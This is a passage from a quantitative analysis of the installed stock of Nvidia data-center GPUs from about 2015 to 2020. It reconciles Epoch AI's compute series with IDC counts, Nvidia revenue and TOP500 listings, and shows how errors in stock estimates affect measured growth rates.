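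Retirements hardly change this. With steady growth and Berkeley Lab's lifetime of 4.4 years, about 403,000 of the 450,000 GPUs would still have been in service. They would have provided more than 95 per cent of the compute, because the retired cards would have been the oldest and slowest.

Only a minority of this compute ran AI. If scientific computing made up two-thirds of the stock, the same share The Next Platform gave it in sales a year later, AI had about 0.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably lower, because AI's share was rising. The total is still the right figure to compare with Epoch AI's series, which also includes scientific machines such as Summit.

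The first value above zero in the series is for the misdated V100s of early 2017. It happens to match this estimate, but shipments in 2015 and 2016 would have roughly doubled the stock by early 2017.

### 2017 to 2019: 520,000 GPUs or 1.5 million

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2019 are equivalent to 520,000 GPUs worldwide (416,000 V100s and 104,000 P100s). But IDC's estimate, which Shehabi and colleagues published, is consistent with up to about 1.5 million data-center GPUs in the United States alone.

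Nvidia's revenue provides a check on both counts. Its Data Center revenue totaled $7,847 million over fiscal 2018 to 2020. None of that came from Mellanox, since NVIDIA (2020) still described the purchase as pending in February 2020.

| Count | GPUs | Revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, worldwide | 520,000 | $15,100 |
| IDC, if the US bought every GPU | up to 1.5 million | at least $5,200 |
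| IDC, if the US bought two-thirds | up to 2.25 million | at least $3,500 |

An average price of $15,100 per GPU is not believable. That is about what Nvidia charged per GPU in its DGX-1 server, so nearly every GPU would have had to be sold inside one of Nvidia's own servers. But The Next Platform guessed that such systems made up at most a quarter of revenue.

Epoch AI's adjustments explain only part of the excess. Its method moves the revenue period back by one quarter and takes 80 per cent of the revenue, which gives about $11,000 per GPU. That is still more than the $9,000 that a V100 cost in an ordinary server.

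The averages from IDC's count are easier to believe. Revenue of $5,200 per GPU would fit if about 40 per cent of the GPUs sold at the V100's $9,000 and the rest at the T4's $2,750. An average of $3,500 would fit only if top cards made up 12 per cent of sales, or about 270,000 units, which is half the number in Epoch AI's series.

The IDC and Epoch AI counts could both be roughly right if they cover different cards. IDC counted data-center GPUs of every kind, while Epoch AI's list of clusters misses most cheap inference cards. For the years before 2019, Epoch AI aimed to collect only the 20 largest clusters.

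The revenue left after paying for the top cards limits how many cheap ones Nvidia could have sold:

$$N_{\text{cheap}}=\frac{R-520{,}000\times p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{cheap}}}$$

*R* is GPU revenue, and the two prices are averages for top and cheap cards. The table uses Epoch AI's 520,000 as the number of top cards. It uses prices of $9,000 for top cards and $2,750 for cheap ones unless a row lists different prices.

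| Assumption | Cheap cards | All GPUs | Revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of revenue came from GPUs | 580,000 | 1.10 million | $5,700 |
| A quarter of revenue came through DGX, at $15,000 per GPU | 870,000 | 1.39 million | $5,700 |
| All revenue came from GPUs | 1.15 million | 1.67 million | $4,700 |
| All revenue came from GPUs, at prices a fifth lower | 1.87 million | 2.39 million | $3,300 |

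The gap between 520,000 and IDC's 1.5 million is 980,000 GPUs. Cheap cards would account for about 60 per cent of it under the first row's assumption, almost 90 per cent under the second row's, and all of it under the others, so they are probably the main reason for the disagreement.

The gap is wider if many GPUs went to other countries. If the US share was two-thirds, IDC's ceiling implies 2.25 million GPUs worldwide, which is possible only at the lowest prices. Nvidia's accounts don't show the US share, because Nvidia assigns revenue by billing address, even when the final customer is in another country. IDC's figure is also a ceiling, so actual US shipments may have been well below 0.5 million a year.

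The result also depends on the number of top cards, since each one brings in as much revenue as about three cheap ones. If Nvidia had sold 650,000 top cards instead of 520,000, the total in the third row would fall from 1.67 million to 1.38 million. A low count of top cards in Epoch AI's series therefore leads to a high estimate of cheap ones.

The disagreement is smaller for compute than for GPU counts. In the DGX row, 870,000 cheap cards at the T4's 65 TFLOPS would add 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about doubling the series' total for 2019. This is an upper limit for that row, because the cheap cards of earlier generations had no tensor cores and were much slower. A threefold gap in the number of GPUs could therefore mean less than a twofold gap in FP16 compute.

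### What share of shipments the TOP500 included

The best year for comparing the TOP500 with shipments is 2018, when Summit, Sierra and ABCI joined the list. The November 2019 TOP500 lists Summit's measured speed as 148.6 petaflops, or 5.4 TFLOPS for each of its 27,648 V100s. At that rate, the three machines' combined 258 petaflops correspond to about 48,000 V100s.

At average 2022 prices, Nvidia's revenue for the year implies 637,000 to 752,000 data-center GPUs, of which the three machines would have received 6 to 8 per cent. Smaller machines also joined the list, so the list's full share of new GPUs was somewhat higher.

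The three machines account for a much larger share of top cards. Their 48,000 V100s are 26 per cent of the roughly 182,000 that Epoch AI's series adds in 2018. Public lists are therefore more useful for counting V100s than for counting all data-center GPUs.

A similar calculation gives the number of GPUs on the whole November 2019 list. According to NVIDIA, GPU-accelerated systems supplied 626 of the list's 1,650 petaflops (38 per cent). At Summit's speed per GPU, that would take about 116,000 V100s, or about 171,000 P100s if the speed is reduced in line with their FP64 peak. The lower figure is probably closer, since CRN reports that 90 of the 136 systems with Nvidia GPUs used V100s. But clusters that ran Linpack less efficiently than Summit would have held more GPUs than this calculation gives.

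The next table compares the list with all the data-center GPUs Nvidia had shipped by each date. The 2015 row assumes every GPU was a K20X. Its lower figure comes from Nvidia's 54 petaflops and its higher figure from the 92.5 petaflops that The Next Platform counted. The 2019 row adds shipments at 2022 prices to the 450,000 that Nvidia announced in 2015.

| Date | GPUs on the list | GPUs shipped to date | Share on the list |
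|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | at most 24,000 | about 92,000 | at most 26% |
| Mid-2015 | 41,000 to 71,000 | 450,000 | 9 to 16% |
| November 2019 | about 116,000 | 2.4 to 2.8 million | 4 to 5% |

Retirements of older GPUs explain little of the fall. Counting only the GPUs still in use in 2019, assuming a 4.4-year lifetime, raises that year's share to 5 or 6 per cent. Most of the growth in shipments went to buyers outside the list, such as hyperscalers.

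The sources agree much more closely on the number of machines with Nvidia GPUs. All give 86 for November 2017. For November 2018, insideHPC's *NVIDIA Powers New Performance Records on TOP500 List* (2018) gives 127, while the count used earlier gives 135. For November 2015, the Nvidia announcement reproduced by Alsop gives 70, and the TOP500's own summary gives 66. Both differences are about 6 per cent. The counts may differ because some include machines with two kinds of accelerator and others don't.

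### How errors in the stock change a growth rate

An error in the starting stock matters less for growth when the period is long. If an analyst understates the starting stock by a factor *k* and gets the final stock right, the measured yearly growth factor over *T* years is

$$g_{\text{measured}}=\left(\frac{C_T}{C_0/k}\right)^{1/T}=g_{\text{true}}\times k^{1/T}$$

where *C*₀ and *C*ₜ are the true stocks at the start and end. The table shows how much too high the yearly growth factor would be.

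| Starting stock understated by a factor of | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 41% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 12% |
| 10 | 216% | 58% | 26% |

If a stock doubled every year, a threefold error would make it seem to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year over five years, but only 2.2 a year over ten.

Small disagreements over counts make little difference to growth rates. Nvidia announced in 2015 that the number of supercomputers with its GPUs had grown by nearly 50 per cent a year over five years. An increase from 10 machines to 70 gives 48 per cent a year, and using the TOP500's count of 66 instead of 70 gives 46 per cent.

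A change in the TOP500's coverage has a larger effect. The number of GPUs on the list rose from at most 24,000 in 2011 to about 116,000 in 2019, which is growth of at least 22 per cent a year. Total GPUs shipped grew by about 50 per cent a year over the same period. An analyst who estimated the 2019 total by assuming that the list covered the same share of GPUs as in 2011 would miss most of the increase.

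The effect of missing chips on growth in Epoch AI's series depends heavily on the starting year. From the end of 2017 to the end of 2019, the series grows by a factor of 4.4 a year. Adding the 1.7 to 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of older chips missing from both dates lowers that to between 3.1 and 3.5. Over the five years from the end of 2019, the series grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, which would still be about 2.05 if the true 2019 stock were twice as large. If the 2024 total omits the same proportion of chips as the 2019 total, the errors cancel and the factor stays at 2.35.

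With the 2015 estimate, growth can be measured over a longer period. The stock grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, from 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in early 2015 to Epoch AI's 136 × 10¹⁸ at the end of 2020. The full range of starting values, from 0.6 to 1.8 × 10¹⁸, puts the annual growth factor between 2.1 and 2.5. If the 2020 total could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to 1.8 to 2.8.

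The number format matters more than either of these errors. The early figure is an FP32 speed, while the 2020 figure is an FP16 speed with tensor cores. The same 2020 chips had about 16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at FP32, so using FP32 for both years gives growth of about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.2.

On the FP16 measure, the remaining uncertainty has a large effect on forecasts. Training runs that start at a thousandth of installed compute and grow 4.1 times a year would need all of it after about 8 years if installed compute grows 1.8 times a year, or after about 18 years if it grows 2.8 times a year.
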